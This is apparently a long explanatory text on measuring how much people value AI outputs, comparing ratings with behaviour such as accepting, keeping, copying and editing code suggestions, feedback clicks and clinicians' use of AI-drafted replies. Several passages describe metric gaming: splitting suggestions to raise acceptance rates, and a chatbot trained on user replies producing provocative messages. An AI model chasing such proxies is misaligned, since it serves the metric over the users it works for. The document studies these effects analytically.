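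Belief in consequences is also hard to study because researchers can't assign it at random. People who think the government reads surveys may be more careful or public-spirited than those who don't, and may answer differently for that reason. Some experiments get round this by setting the odds that answers will have consequences. Others also assign the values, for example by telling a participant she will receive $12 if the group votes yes. Most of these find that people vote truthfully. But because participants are told their values, these experiments can't show whether people know what a park is worth to them.

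Zawojska and Czajkowski conclude that stated and true preferences are the same whenever a study meets the conditions. Only a handful of studies meet them, and the review sets aside most of the contrary studies because they don't. For the rest, it explains overstatement by people wanting the product launched, understatement by their wanting a lower price, and matching values by the possibility that the two motives cancelled out. Each explanation is plausible, but a theory that fits all three results gains little support from any of them. The experiments that vary the odds are better evidence because their results could have contradicted the theory, and Cummings and Taylor's partly did.

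Little and colleagues' data similarly suggest that something besides incentives may affect whether a gap appears. Open-ended questions about public goods also reduced the probability of a gap, by about 34 percentage points, although the theory gives people no reason to answer such questions truthfully. This estimate is less certain than the one for referendums, and these questions made up only 6% of the comparisons.

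### Cheap talk, certainty questions and other corrections

Researchers have two broad ways to reduce hypothetical bias. They can change the survey before people answer, or they can adjust the answers afterwards.

The best-known change to the survey is a "cheap talk" script, which tells respondents that people in surveys like this one tend to overstate what they would pay. Researchers can also remind respondents of their budget and what else they could do with the money. Afterwards, they can ask those who said yes how certain they are and count the uncertain answers as no. They can also run a small experiment with real payments and use the result to scale down the amounts stated in a larger survey.

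Nine of the studies in Murphy and colleagues' meta-analysis reported results both with and without a correction. The correction reduced the average ratio in all nine, with the median falling from 2.66 to 1.18 and the mean from 5.42 to 1.59. These studies had unusually large gaps to begin with, so the same correction might achieve less in an ordinary survey. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that cheap talk works better when the actual bias is larger. They suggest that some earlier experiments may have found no effect because there was little bias to remove. Cheap talk also worked better for public goods and when combined with a budget reminder or another correction.

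Little and colleagues estimate that cheap talk reduces the probability of a significant gap by about 44 percentage points, and that a certainty correction reduces it by about 68. In a broader meta-analysis, *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) drew on 131 studies after reviewing more than 500. They found that cheap talk, certainty questions and consequentiality all helped to reduce the bias, as did choice experiments, in which people pick between options that differ in price and other features.

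The certainty correction has the largest effect in Little and colleagues' results, but it also gives the researcher the most freedom. Suppose 40 out of 100 people say they would pay $20 for something, but only 25 out of 100 in a second group buy it when they have to pay. The researcher asks the 40 to rate their certainty from 1 to 10. Counting only those who answer 7 or more might leave 31 buyers, a cut-off of 8 might leave 24, and a cut-off of 9 might leave 15. Here, 8 comes closest to the 25 who paid. But a survey is most useful when there are no real purchases to compare it with, and then the researcher has to borrow a cut-off from a study of a different good.

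Even if the totals match exactly, the predictions might be wrong about individuals, because the 24 people who were most certain may include some who wouldn't have paid and leave out some hesitant people who would have.

### Real payments for AI

The payment experiments above concern goods such as hunting permits, strawberries and public programmes, so their ratios don't transfer directly to AI, but the same designs can be used. A company that asks users whether they would pay $20 a month for a new AI feature is in the same position as the firm with an unlaunched product. Users can say yes to get the feature built and decide later whether to pay, so the company should expect too many yeses. To find out how many, it could offer the feature for sale to one random group and ask another whether they would buy it, varying the price within each group.

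A second design, modelled on the cheques for goose permits, would suit a service that people already use. A researcher could offer subscribers different amounts of money to give up a chatbot for a month, enforce the deal, and ask a separate group what they would accept. As with the permits, the result would be a selling price, so the researcher should compare it only with a hypothetical selling price.

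Both designs put a value on access to a system, whereas most ratings concern single answers. Dividing a rating of 80 out of 100 by 1.35 wouldn't give a true rating, because a rating isn't an amount of money. The experiments that changed the odds of a vote being binding are more useful for understanding ratings. An annotator who compares two answers also makes a single choice between two options, but *p*, the probability that her choice is binding, is zero because she won't use either answer. A developer could change that by recruiting people with a real task, such as a letter they have to send, and telling a random half of them that they will get only the draft they pick. If those people chose differently from the other half, the difference would show how much having no stake in the choice had affected the ratings.

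## Which actions show that someone valued an AI output?

In general, the more people give up to take an action, the better evidence it is that they valued something, but the harder it is to trace to a particular output. An annotator gives up nothing by preferring one answer to another. A programmer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion gives up very little, because she can delete it a second later. Paying for a month's access costs her money, but the payment covers hundreds of answers and doesn't show which of them she valued.

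### Accepting and copying

Code editors show suggestions as grey text at the cursor and record whether the programmer takes them.

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{suggestions accepted}}{\text{suggestions shown}}$$

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) reported an acceptance rate of 27% for GitHub Copilot's suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of 31% at JetBrains, which also makes programming tools. Programmers accept suggestions within seconds and often check the code later, so acceptance mainly shows that a suggestion looked worth having.

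Accepting a suggestion may not show that someone valued it. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), by Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, students who pressed Tab more often also accepted more of the wrong suggestions the researchers had planted. Acceptance also varies with working habits. Ziegler and colleagues found that American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions in weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The day itself mattered very little, but people accepted fewer suggestions when they coded at times unusual for them.

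A tool's developer can also raise its acceptance rate without helping users. Suppose a programmer accepts 3 suggestions out of 10. If the tool split every suggestion in half and showed the second half only after she accepted the first, she would probably accept 6 out of 13. Her acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 46%, even though the file would contain the same code. Ziegler and colleagues warned about this trick, and GitHub's *The road to better completions* later acknowledged that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions.

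Two other measures cover some of what acceptance misses.

$$\text{cancel rate} = \frac{\text{suggestions cancelled}}{\text{suggestions shown}}$$

$$\text{ratio of completed code} = \frac{\text{characters inserted by completion}}{\text{all characters written}}$$

De Moor and colleagues count a suggestion as cancelled if the user presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. They leave out suggestions that the user types past, because a deliberate cancellation is more likely to mean annoyance. But someone who clicks elsewhere may just have remembered another task.

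The JetBrains team also tested a filter that hid suggestions users seemed likely to reject. In A/B tests, which assign users at random to versions of a product, the filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The ratio of completed code fell by 10% to 14%, although these falls were not statistically significant in such small groups. There is therefore no sign that users got more code from the suggestions, even though they accepted a larger share of them.

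Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Lines* that acceptance rates don't suit chatbots, because chat users don't necessarily accept anything. The nearest equivalent is copying, which a product can log when someone presses the copy button. The text then usually leaves the system, and the user may paste it into a report or into a search engine to check a claim they doubt. Someone who only wanted an explanation may value the answer without copying any of it.

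### Editing and keeping

Developers can measure editing by comparing the output with the user's later version. One common formula is

$$\text{normalised edit distance} = \frac{L(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where *a* is the original text, *b* is the edited text and |*a*| is the number of characters in *a*. *L*, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A result of 0 means no change, and 1 means a complete rewrite.

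The size of an edit can be a poor guide to its importance. Hutchison and colleagues describe a misleading suggestion, `count--`, which subtracts one from a counter, where the student needs `count++`, which adds one. Correcting it changes two of the seven characters, an edit distance of 29%. Ziegler and colleagues call a suggestion "mostly unchanged" if the distance is below 33%, so this one would qualify even though it does the opposite of what the student wanted. Large edits can also mislead, because people rewrite good text to suit their own style or an employer's rules.

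Keeping is a matter of what remains after a set time *t*:

$$\text{survival}(t) = \frac{\text{accepted suggestions unchanged after } t}{\text{accepted suggestions}}$$

Ziegler and colleagues measured survival at four points. These are averages across Copilot users.

| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
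| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

After ten minutes, users had altered more than half of the suggestions they had accepted, but about three-quarters were still recognisable. It isn't obvious how long to wait before checking what remains. Thirty seconds may be too short for someone to find a bug, while a change made after a week may have more to do with a new plan for the program than with the suggestion. Text can also survive because nobody has looked at it again.

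Coding agents edit files themselves, so they need a slightly different measure. Cursor, which makes a code editor, tracks whether an agent's edits persist in the codebase. It reported a 2.28% improvement for one update to its model.

### One invented hour of programming

Suppose a code editor shows a programmer 20 suggestions in an hour. She accepts 12, cancels 2 and types past the other 6. The accepted suggestions contain 360 characters, and she types another 1,440 herself. Ten minutes after she accepted each one, 3 are unchanged, 3 are mostly unchanged, and she has rewritten or deleted the other 6. The 3 unchanged suggestions are short, totaling 60 characters.

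| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |
| Cancel rate | 2 ÷ 20 | 10% |
| Ratio of completed code | 360 ÷ 1,800 | 20% |
| Edit distance for one line of 40 characters, 10 of them replaced | 10 ÷ 40 | 0.25 |
| Survival after 10 minutes, unchanged | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% |
| Survival after 10 minutes, mostly unchanged | 6 ÷ 12 | 50% |
| Unchanged accepted characters as a share of all characters written | 60 ÷ 1,800 | 3% |

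Her acceptance rate is more than double the 2022 Copilot average, but both of her survival figures are well below the Copilot averages. The log is consistent with two explanations. She may have accepted lines without reading them and then spent the hour fixing them, or she may have used them as rough templates, which Ziegler and colleagues think can be worth more than a perfect but obvious line.

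The acceptance rate also depends on what counts as acceptance. Hutchison and colleagues count a suggestion as rejected if the user edits or deletes it immediately after pressing Tab. If the programmer did that to 7 of the 12 suggestions she accepted, her acceptance rate for the same hour would be 25%.

### Asking again

A chatbot user who doesn't like an answer can regenerate it or rephrase the request. Both actions happen soon after the answer, so they are easy to link to it. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) includes rephrasing, interrupting and giving up partway through among the signs of dissatisfaction with conversational assistants.

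But people also ask again because they have thought of something new. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), Kikuta studied real requests to change code or text that a chatbot had written. In one case, the assistant had polished an email asking for a training session, and the user then wanted to add that the team's regular Monday meeting could host it, which the assistant couldn't have known. The published scores imply that roughly a quarter of the requests in the test data added such information. Regenerating is also ambiguous, since someone choosing a title for a story may want ten options even if the first was good.

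The wording of a user's next message helps show whether they valued an output. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of Google programmers' messages to a coding assistant. About 7% of messages were negative, 1% were positive, and most were neutral instructions. Conversations with negative messages lasted about 10 turns, compared with 4 for neutral ones, so a long conversation can mean that the user is stuck.

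Treating every reply as a success can also change what a chatbot does. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested several signals of a good message, including whether the user replied. Using replies as the signal produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provoking people gets replies. However, annotators preferred the messages produced using one signal based on longer conversations to the original chatbot's messages, so continued chatting has some value as evidence.

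### Returning, paying and switching

Whether someone comes back takes days or weeks to observe. The usual measure is retention:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{users active in both periods}}{\text{users active in the first period}}$$

If 200 people use a chatbot in March and 150 of them use it again in April, retention is 75%. A count of daily active users, which GitHub offers Copilot customers, doesn't measure retention because newcomers can replace the people who leave. Retention also depends on what counts as active use. Nam and colleagues counted a single request in the following four weeks as a return.

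People may return to an assistant out of habit, because it is built into software they already use, or because their employer allows no other. They may stop because a project has ended. Nam and colleagues add that retention takes a long time to measure and doesn't show why someone left. In their data, the tone of a user's messages correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether the user returned.

Payment is a stronger commitment, but it depends on the price and who pays. An employee with a company licence has paid nothing, and a subscriber may have forgotten to cancel. De Moor and colleagues think users are unlikely to pay for a tool that makes them feel 20% faster when their work actually takes 20% longer. This seems optimistic, because people who believe they are faster have no obvious reason to cancel.

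Switching to a rival shows that a customer prefers it at the two products' current prices, but the reason may be a discount or an outage instead of better answers. The first company sees only that the customer has left, unless it asks why or both products run on a platform that logs each choice. Staying is weaker evidence than switching, because changing products may mean losing saved conversations, learning a new interface or getting an employer's approval.

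### Why a thumbs-up is a stated preference

Pressing the thumbs-up button is an action, but it only expresses an opinion, so it is a stated preference, like a rating. A user can approve of an answer and never use it, or mark it down and copy it anyway. The advantage of a thumbs-up over most annotation is that the user knows what she needed.

Very few people press the button. Among the Google programmers, Nam and colleagues found thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback on 0.6% of turns. This would matter less if those who clicked were typical, but Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that dissatisfied users are more likely to click. Suppose a share *q* of users are satisfied, satisfied users click with probability *u*, and dissatisfied users click with probability *d*. If everyone who clicks is honest, then

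$$\text{share of clicks that are thumbs-up} = \frac{qu}{qu + (1-q)d}$$

If 80% of users in 10,000 conversations are satisfied, and 0.5% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up while 5% of the others click thumbs-down, there will be 40 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so only 29% of the feedback is positive. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a similar gap in a real product, where 34% of the feedback was positive but the corrected estimate of true quality was 83%. That example comes from their own earlier publication.

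Correcting the bias requires knowing something about who clicks. The same 40 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down would appear if only 50% of users were satisfied, and 0.8% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users clicked. Morandi and Viswanathan tested corrections on simulated feedback, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. With rough assumptions about response rates, their best method was off by 4 to 13 percentage points. Methods without those assumptions were off by 22 to 33 points.

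If *u* and *d* are the same for two versions of a chatbot, the version with the larger proportion of satisfied users will still have the higher share of thumbs-up. The comparison fails if the new version changes who clicks, perhaps because its buttons are more prominent. Asking everyone for feedback more often also has a drawback, since earlier research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) suggests that frequent requests can reduce satisfaction.

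### Silence and good abandonment

Most users give no feedback. Someone who reads an answer and leaves may have found what she needed or may have given up. Search engine researchers faced this problem long before chatbots, and they usually treated a click on a result as a success and a search without one as a failure.

Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) questioned that reading in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. They called a search abandoned if no click or further search followed within 24 hours. They counted an abandonment as good if the results page itself had met the user's need, as when someone looks up tomorrow's weather.

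Researchers sampled abandoned Google searches from the United States, Japan and China and first judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. The share judged answerable or possibly answerable ranged from 19% for computer searches in Japan to 55% for phone searches in the United States. For those searches, Google's actual results page clearly or possibly met the need in an average of 56% of cases on computers and 70% on phones. One failure was a search for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport, which had a short answer that the page didn't show. All of these figures depend on the researchers' guesses about what people wanted, since they couldn't ask the searchers.

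Later researchers, including Khabsa, Crook and colleagues in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (2016), worked on measures of search success that allow for good abandonment. In a recent example from Microsoft, where search pages now often include AI-written answers, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues asked trained judges to review whole search sessions, including video recordings (*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, 2026). The judges considered 53.2% of abandoned searches successful and 6.5% of searches with clicks unsuccessful. The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult sessions, so these aren't the rates for ordinary searches.

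The Microsoft team then trained a model to predict the judges' verdicts from behaviour. For an abandoned search, a reasonable time on the page counts as a good sign only if the user didn't scroll down immediately, search deep into the page or struggle to reword the query. A long visit with lots of scrolling and rewording suggests failure. On abandoned searches, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing and 45% for Microsoft's previous rule.

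The model can change how a team interprets an experiment. In one test of a new ranking system, clicks improved but predicted good abandonment declined, so the team investigated instead of launching it. But the model is still based on outsiders' judgements of whether searchers succeeded. Hwang and colleagues didn't ask the searchers themselves, and someone who leaves happy with a wrong answer may behave just like someone who leaves with a right one.

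A user's silence is harder to interpret with chatbots. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) notes that users are more likely to abandon each session when a system generates its answers. About a third of the conversations that Nam and colleagues studied contained only one user message, so there was no follow-up to analyse. Mouse movements may help, and they were essential to the model of user preferences in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. Without such evidence, a developer should record the outcome of a one-message conversation as unknown, because counting it as a success or a failure would be a guess.

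## Do programmers keep the code suggestions they say are useful?

Programmers who say an AI coding tool makes them more productive accept more of its suggestions, but they don't keep a larger share of the ones they accept. Ziegler and colleagues found this in a 2022 study that matched survey answers to usage logs from the early days of GitHub Copilot. The model was much older than the ones programmers use now, but de Moor and colleagues at JetBrains still cited the study in 2026 as a reason to track acceptance.

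### The 2022 Copilot survey

The researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying Copilot for free. They matched 2,047 responses, about 12% of the number emailed, to four weeks of usage logs. Respondents used a five-point scale to agree or disagree with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." The researchers averaged each person's answers into one productivity score and compared it with that person's logged usage.

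| Measure from the usage logs | Correlation with reported productivity |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.24 |
| Suggestions accepted per hour | 0.21 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.17 |
| Characters accepted per hour | 0.16 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of suggestions accepted | 0.04 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of suggestions accepted | 0.00 |

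A correlation of 0.24 is very unlikely to be chance in a sample this large, but acceptance accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the productivity score (0.24 squared). De Moor and colleagues call the relationship strong, which seems too generous. GitHub's *Research* (2022), the company's public account of the work, divided users into four groups by how useful they found Copilot and described a "stark difference" in their acceptance rates. That description and the low correlation can both be true. If both measures follow bell curves, the quarter of users who found Copilot most useful would have an average acceptance rate about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the quarter who found it least useful. The gap would be obvious on a chart, even though many people in the two groups would have similar acceptance rates.

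The zero in the last row surprised the researchers. GitHub concluded that developers didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a suitable starting point. This may be right, but the correlations compare people with each other, and a very selective programmer can have a high survival rate while getting little out of the tool. Suppose two programmers each see 100 suggestions. One accepts 10 and keeps 9 of them unchanged, and the other accepts 40 and keeps 20. The first has a survival rate of 90% and the second 50%, but the second has more than twice as much usable code and may well be happier with the tool, even though both might hate fixing bad suggestions.

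Dividing by the number of suggestions shown avoids this problem, since the two programmers then score 9% and 20%. That version did correlate with reported productivity, at 0.17, but less strongly than acceptance alone, which ignores whether the code survived.

The survey also asked about Copilot as a whole, not about particular suggestions, so it can show that satisfied people accept more suggestions but not whether programmers keep the ones they would call useful.

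Perceived productivity is a weak standard for several reasons. People had to judge from memory how fast they would have worked without the tool. All 12 statements were favourable to Copilot and the answers were highly correlated, so someone who simply liked it may have agreed with everything. Respondents had volunteered for a preview and then for a survey, and they accepted slightly more suggestions than other users. Accepting suggestions could also raise perceived productivity, if people who often press Tab conclude that the tool must be helping. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only correlation, and that a programmer whose faulty Tab key accepted 80% of suggestions would probably not get more done.

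Companies that adopt these tools often collect both developers' ratings and data on what they accept. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a rollout to more than 400 developers at a business-data company. The developers accepted 33% of suggestions and 20% of suggested lines, and satisfaction was 72%. Developers can be satisfied with a tool while rejecting most of its suggestions, because ignoring a bad one takes very little effort and a tool that helps one time in three may be well worth having. The difference between 33% and 20% is more informative because, if both figures cover the same suggestions, the accepted ones were on average about half as long as the rejected ones.

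### What students did after pressing Tab

Hutchison and colleagues recorded what 55 programming students did with each one-line suggestion during an exercise of up to an hour. These are the averages per student.

| What the student did | Number of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Accepted it and left it alone at first | 18.4 |
| Accepted it, then edited it immediately | 17.7 |
| Accepted it, then deleted it immediately | 0.6 |
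| Ignored it | 36.3 |

The acceptance rate is 50% if every accepted suggestion counts, but 25% if those that students immediately edited or deleted count as rejections. Students edited about half of the suggestions they accepted with Tab but deleted fewer than 2% of them. This fits GitHub's idea of a suggestion as a starting point, but it also fits students accepting lines before reading them and then having to fix them. Students also differed widely. The standard deviations for accepting and editing were both about 30, so a few heavy users probably account for much of the total.

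The planted errors help to separate these explanations. Students who accepted suggestions with Tab more often also tended to accept a larger share of the wrong lines (a correlation of 0.73), but part of this is automatic, since anyone who presses Tab every time will accept every planted error. A better test of judgement would compare how often the same student accepts right and wrong lines. If a student accepts 60% of the right lines and 10% of the wrong ones, her acceptance is good evidence that a line is correct, but if she accepts 60% of both, it is no evidence at all.

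Accepting wrong lines correlated only weakly with the number of tests students' programs passed (−0.17), as did the overall rate of accepting suggestions with Tab (−0.10). Students could run their code, see it fail and fix it, so accepting a wrong line didn't have to lower the final score. Students who looked at suggestions for longer before acting accepted fewer of the planted errors but also passed slightly fewer tests. This was a single exercise in one university course, and few scores fell in the middle, with 22 of the 55 students passing all 26 tests.

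### Habits and comments

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 66,000 suggestions that a large technology company logged over six months from 113 developers on 12 projects. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted a larger share in the previous week, and if acceptance on the project had been high. The length of a suggestion, its similarity to the code above it and the time of day made no noticeable difference, though facts about the suggestion should help to predict acceptance if it mainly reflects quality.

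The researchers also checked how often each developer had recently edited accepted suggestions, since frequent edits might be a sign of disappointment. The frequency of these edits didn't distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones either. As in the 2022 survey, having to rework suggestions seems to have had little connection with people's willingness to accept them.

They then trained a small model to predict each decision before the suggestion appeared on screen. It used the history of the developer and the project and the version of the coding software, and was right 92% of the time on a balanced test set. They also report how much this improved on directly asking a large language model, which implies that the language model was right about 49% of the time, no better than chance. The two most important inputs were the software version and the developer's past acceptance rate.

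Acceptance may still depend on more than habit. A developer may have a high rate because her work is repetitive and the tool is good at it. Length and similarity are crude descriptions of a suggestion, and none of the measures covered whether the code was correct. Quality may explain why acceptance was higher on older software versions. The company thinks its model had learned from older code and so suited newer libraries less well. But the results do make it risky to compare acceptance rates between tools with different users, because a tool whose users accept readily will look better even if its suggestions are the same.

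How code is presented can also change what people use. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, ran an online experiment with 173 JavaScript programmers. Each person tried to solve a programming puzzle alone, then received a correct solution written by GPT-4 and could revise their own program. Some people saw a solution with comments, which are notes that explain code but don't affect how it runs, and others saw one without. The researchers measured adoption by comparing each person's final program with GPT-4's, ignoring the comments.

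People adopted more of the code when it had comments (a coefficient of 0.336 on the paper's similarity score, p = 0.027), and more expert programmers did not clearly adopt more or less of it. The evidence is fairly thin. The paper calls its overall statistical model significant but prints a p-value of 0.46. This is probably a misprint, since the F statistic implies about 0.046, but that is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold. GPT-4 also wrote the commented and uncommented versions separately, so the code may have differed in other small ways.

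Participants in the same experiment rated how far they trusted AI code generators and whether they thought these tools would benefit programmers. Their answers didn't predict how much of the AI's code they used. Attitudes may have had little room to matter, because a working solution was on the screen, the researchers had promised a bonus for good code, and only seven people left their own programs unchanged. A general opinion about AI is also a poor predictor of a decision about one puzzle.

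The experiment used only correct solutions, so it can't show whether comments also make people more likely to adopt bad code. But Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which even poor comments made code seem more readable, so comments on bad code might raise both an annotator's rating and a programmer's likelihood of using it.

### Copilot Arena

The studies so far look at one tool at a time, but *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used acceptance to compare 10 models. Its free extension for a popular code editor shows two completions from different models, one above the other. Programmers can press Tab to accept the top one, press Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignore both and keep typing. The system records each acceptance as a vote. The order is random, and the completions appear together so that a faster model gains no advantage.

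Voting on suggestions comes close to the binding choice that economists recommend, because the programmer gets the code she picks. It isn't fully binding, since she can delete the code a moment later, and the votes don't record whether she did. The researchers suggest that future work also measure how long the code persists.

Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes, taking a median of 7 seconds to choose after seeing the completions. The system served more than 4.5 million suggestions, about 390 per vote, though many may never have appeared on screen. The votes therefore show which completion was better only in the unusual cases where at least one was worth accepting. Slow responses also reduced the number of votes. The researchers changed how they paired the models to cut the typical delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

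They turned the votes into a ranking with the same Bradley–Terry method that chat leaderboards use, then compared it with other rankings of the same models.

| Other ranking | Rank correlation with Copilot Arena |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding questions | 0.62 |
| Chatbot Arena, all questions | 0.48 |
| Three sets of fixed coding problems | −0.15 to 0.10 |

On this evidence, Chatbot Arena's votes on chat answers are a better guide to what programmers accept than scores on standard problems are. But 10 models are very few for comparing rankings, and some of the other lists didn't include all of them. Moving one model five places reduces a perfect correlation to 0.82. With 10 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even the correlation of 0.62 falls just short. The difference between 0.62 and 0.48 could easily be chance.

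Chi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the tasks. Copilot Arena's users were working on their own projects in 103 programming languages, and most completions had to fit between existing pieces of code. Only 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding questions involve this kind of completion, and only 40% include any code. Many of its users want an explanation instead. The fixed problems often resemble programming competition questions, but algorithm puzzles made up only 18% of Copilot Arena's data.

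To test this explanation, the researchers checked whether the models' win rates changed with the kind of work, counting a change when one model's win rate against another differed by more than about 17 percentage points. Win rates changed in 31% of the possible cases between algorithm puzzles and ordinary website and server code, but in only 7% between Python and other languages. Smaller models tended to do better on work that resembled the fixed problems, perhaps because their training had included a lot of it. Some of these changes are probably noise, because an average pair of models had about 258 votes, of which only about 46 would have concerned algorithm puzzles.

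The researchers' prompting method also affected what users saw. When filling a gap, chat models often repeated code that was already in the file, so the researchers had them write a longer snippet that included some of the surrounding code, and then removed the overlap. On a separate set of test problems, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 56% to 73% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7% to 49%. A model that people like in a chat window could therefore do badly in an editor because of formatting, even if it writes good code. The 10 models are now long out of date, but the same difficulty arises whenever someone uses chat votes to choose a model for another kind of product.

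### What toolmakers count

Toolmakers have good reason to look beyond the acceptance rate, because they can raise it by showing fewer suggestions. Suppose users accept 30 of 100 suggestions. A filter then hides 35 of the 100, including 3 that users would have accepted. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 42%, but users accept 10% fewer suggestions.

The JetBrains filter may have worked this way, but its tests were too small to establish that users got less code. De Moor and colleagues also report a larger experiment, with about 3,500 users, on a model that decides when to request a suggestion. Acceptance rose by 2.7% and cancellations fell by 4.5%, but the share of code from completions fell by 2.4%, and this time the fall was statistically significant. Neither acceptance nor the share of code from completions can show whether users were better off, since the suggestions they no longer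 saw may have been distracting.

The experiment also shows why old logs don't reliably predict how people will respond to a new version. The model blocked around 20% of requests, but suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, because people changed how they worked with the tool in ways that gave it more opportunities to make suggestions.

JetBrains' main measure of quality is the share of code that comes from completions. This is a better measure than acceptance because splitting a suggestion in two doesn't raise the share. But it counts characters when the tool inserts them, so it includes code that the programmer deletes a minute later. According to de Moor and colleagues, Cursor has trained its completion model on users' live decisions to accept or reject suggestions, so the model is partly trained to get its suggestions accepted. Cursor also measures whether its coding agent's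 edits persist, which is closer to counting the code that users keep.

All of these are companies' accounts of their own products, based on private logs that outsiders can't check. If companies optimised for kept code, a tool could improve its survival rate by offering only obvious lines that nobody would bother to change, and a suggestion that helped someone find a better approach would count as a failure if it was then replaced.

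### Feeling faster and working faster

Programmers could like a tool, accept its code and keep that code without saving any time. De Moor and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. For a job that would take an hour without AI, that would mean spending 72 minutes and believing it took about 50.

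The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones. People's misjudgement of their own speed is more relevant here, because Ziegler and colleagues relied on the same kind of judgement. However, a survey could still rank users or tools correctly if everyone overestimates their speed by a similar amount.

Ziegler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 25 people used both Copilot and an older completion tool. Copilot made no measurable difference to how long they took, despite very positive feedback, and their survey answers had no significant correlation with their times. With 25 people, though, a correlation would have to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed one as weak as the 0.24 in the Copilot survey. Larger comparisons of several models are rare. RealHumanEval, a 2024 user study, tested six models, but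 Chi and colleagues note that they were no longer state of the art by the following year.

Time spent on a single task also doesn't measure what happens to the code later. De Moor and colleagues cite a large 2025 survey by Google Cloud that linked AI use to a 5% increase in how much software teams delivered and a 10% increase in how unstable those deliveries were. They also cite an analysis of code repositories that found duplicated code and rapid rewriting became more common as AI use grew. Neither result proves that AI was the cause. But even if a programmer keeps a line for ten minutes, or until the task is finished, a colleague may still have to replace it the following month.

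## Do people send or rewrite the text that raters prefer?

Clinicians who rate AI-drafted replies to patients usually rate them well, but clinicians who find such drafts in their own inboxes often ignore them. Many hospitals let patients send questions through a website, and medical records software can now draft an answer. The clinician can start from the draft or from a blank page, and she is responsible for whatever she sends. She has to check the draft by reading it, since she can't run it to see whether it works, as a programmer can with code.

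### How clinicians rate the drafts

In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate draft replies to 51 messages from cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. The clinicians didn't know which of three systems had written each draft. One came from Epic, which makes the hospital's records software. The other two were the hospital's own, and in each, one model looked up the patient's records and another wrote the reply.

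| Writer of the draft | Overall quality (1 to 5) | Editing needed (1 = none, 4 = major) |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| Hospital system with GPT-4.1 | 4.27 | 1.46 |
| Hospital system with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.39 | 1.41 |

The clinicians thought about 70% of the hospital systems' drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. The systems ranked in the same order on both scales, but the same people filled in both and nobody edited or sent a draft, so both measure only stated preferences. The raters also agreed far more about empathy (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.61) than about correctness (0.25), although clinicians would most need to fix factual errors. The researchers left out messages that relied on information the models couldn't see, which are common in real inboxes.

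*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes an earlier study in which health professionals compared a chatbot's and a doctor's answers to 195 questions from a public online forum. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations. The chatbot's answers were much longer, and the questions came without a full medical history.

### What happens in a real inbox

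Researchers at New York University have collected both ratings and records of use. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024) asked 16 primary care physicians to rate replies by AI and by health professionals. The physicians considered the two comparable in quality and preferred the AI's style and empathy. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians used AI drafts about 20% of the time, over ten months and more than 55,000 patient messages.

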